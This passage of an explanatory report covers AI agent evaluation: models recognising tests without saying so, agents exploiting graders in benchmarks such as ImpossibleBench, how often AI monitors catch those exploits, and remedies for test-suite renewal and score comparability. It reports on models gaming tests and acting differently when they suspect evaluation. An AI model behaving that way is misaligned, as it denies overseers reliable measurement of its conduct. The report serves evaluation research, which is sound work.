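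The stages came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The rise was also small or uncertain on two of the four main coding evaluations. When Højmark and colleagues tested their method on models trained to please a known party, it usually identified the right party but often failed for the model trained to please users. Their case is strongest on the comparison between early and late stages, where they found that none of several other explanations, such as better recall of the documents, accounted for the change.

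### Agents that recognize a test

If a model can aim at a grader, it matters whether the model can detect one. Developers report on this in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of test runs where the model said it was being evaluated rose from 20% to 80% over training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model remarked so often on being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

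Li and colleagues also tested directly whether models can tell tests from real use. They showed twelve models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use and asked which were which. Given a random record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Because the models were asked, these results don't show how often models consider the question during their work.

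A model's answers are a poor guide to whether it has recognized a test. Heidari and colleagues found signals inside six open-weight models that distinguished test questions from ordinary chat, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no hint that the model had recognized a test. The signals may partly reflect the style of benchmark questions, since they predicted the models' remarks about being tested little or no better than a random signal would. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. This could mean that it recognized tests less often, or that it recognized them just as often but mentioned them less.

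Recognising a test undermines it only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that raised or lowered models' awareness of being tested. Some changed how safely the models acted, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. Another experiment found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

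*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that if the tasks in a test match those in real use, whatever makes a model suspicious in the test will also make it suspicious in use, so its test behaviour will still be representative. For example, a customer who writes at 3 a.m. about eleven leaking kettles may look like a test to the shop's agent even when she is real. The argument is good, but it covers only suspicion that comes from the task. If every practice customer is called Jane Doe and every order number ends in 000, those details reveal the test, and the shop has to make its practice data more realistic.

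### Which premise each remedy repairs

Four remedies come up repeatedly, and each helps with a different part of the inference.

| Remedy | Premise it helps most | What it leaves unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping tests back | The agent passes by doing the task | Wrong tests and missing requirements |
| Renewing tasks from live use | The suite covers what matters | Faulty graders and harms that are rare in use |
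| Generating variants | The agent passes by doing the task, and not from memory | Situations outside the template |
| Reading transcripts | The tests are right | Anything the agent notices but doesn't write |

Hiding tests from agents works well against shortcuts that depend on seeing them. In *ImpossibleBench*, it reduced exploitation almost to zero, but agents also did worse on the original, fair tasks because they lost useful feedback. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored that performance and still prevented some of the exploitation. But hiding tests during a run is not enough if the answers are public. Agents never see SWE-bench's tests while they work, yet the benchmark was still contaminated through training.

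The best evidence for renewing a test suite from live use comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut real ChatGPT conversations off at a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then used the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release. Among all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For disallowed content alone, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a fixed set of deliberately difficult prompts. Models also took the simulated conversations for tests about as often as they did real traffic, so renewal also helps with the problem of models recognising tests.

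The forecasts were weaker on exact rates. For GPT-5.4, they were no better overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. One kind of misbehaviour was 21 times more common than predicted, apparently mainly because the simulation didn't match the real setting closely enough. Williams and colleagues found it especially hard to simulate tools that depend on outside records, which are almost all the tools a refund agent uses.

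Generated variants change the names, amounts and wording of a task while keeping its structure. This stops an agent from passing because it remembers that the kettle cost $40, but it doesn't add situations that nobody thought of. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, benchmarks built from templates were no less saturated than others. Variants worded in ways no customer would write may even make a test easier to recognize as a test.

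People find unfair tests by reading transcripts, which also expose shortcuts that leave a trace. For large suites, developers use AI monitors, with uneven results. In *ImpossibleBench*, monitors caught 86% to 89% of exploits on the short puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the larger software problems, where a false pass does more harm.

### What renewal costs in comparability

When a test suite changes, its new scores are not comparable with its old ones. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives the example of a combined index of model performance published by the company Artificial Analysis. The index has had three named versions since 2024, and the company has recalculated it at least five more times without changing its name. Typical scores for the same models fell to between 56% and 88% of their earlier values. A reader who joined the old and new figures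 into one line would wrongly conclude that the models had suddenly become worse.

*MMBench-Live* (2026), which updates a benchmark for models that work with images, found that the overall order of models stayed largely the same. But a shop can't tell from a ranking alone whether its agent has improved since spring.

The usual answer is to run some of the same agents on both versions, as *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) recommends. Suppose the spring agent scored 90% on the old suite and 78% on the new one, and the autumn agent scores 84% on the new one. The new tasks are harder, and the autumn agent does six points better on them than the spring agent did. If the shop hadn't run the spring agent on the new suite, it would see only a drop from 90% to 84% and could mistake it for a decline in the agent.

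Running one shared agent on both suites may not be enough to convert scores between them, because a new suite can stretch the scale as well as shift it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared seven models on two versions of METR's time-horizon tests. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so no fixed correction would convert one into the other. The shop would do better to keep several past versions of its agent, including weak ones, and run them on both suites. It has to do this before suppliers withdraw the underlying models, because nobody can run those versions afterward.
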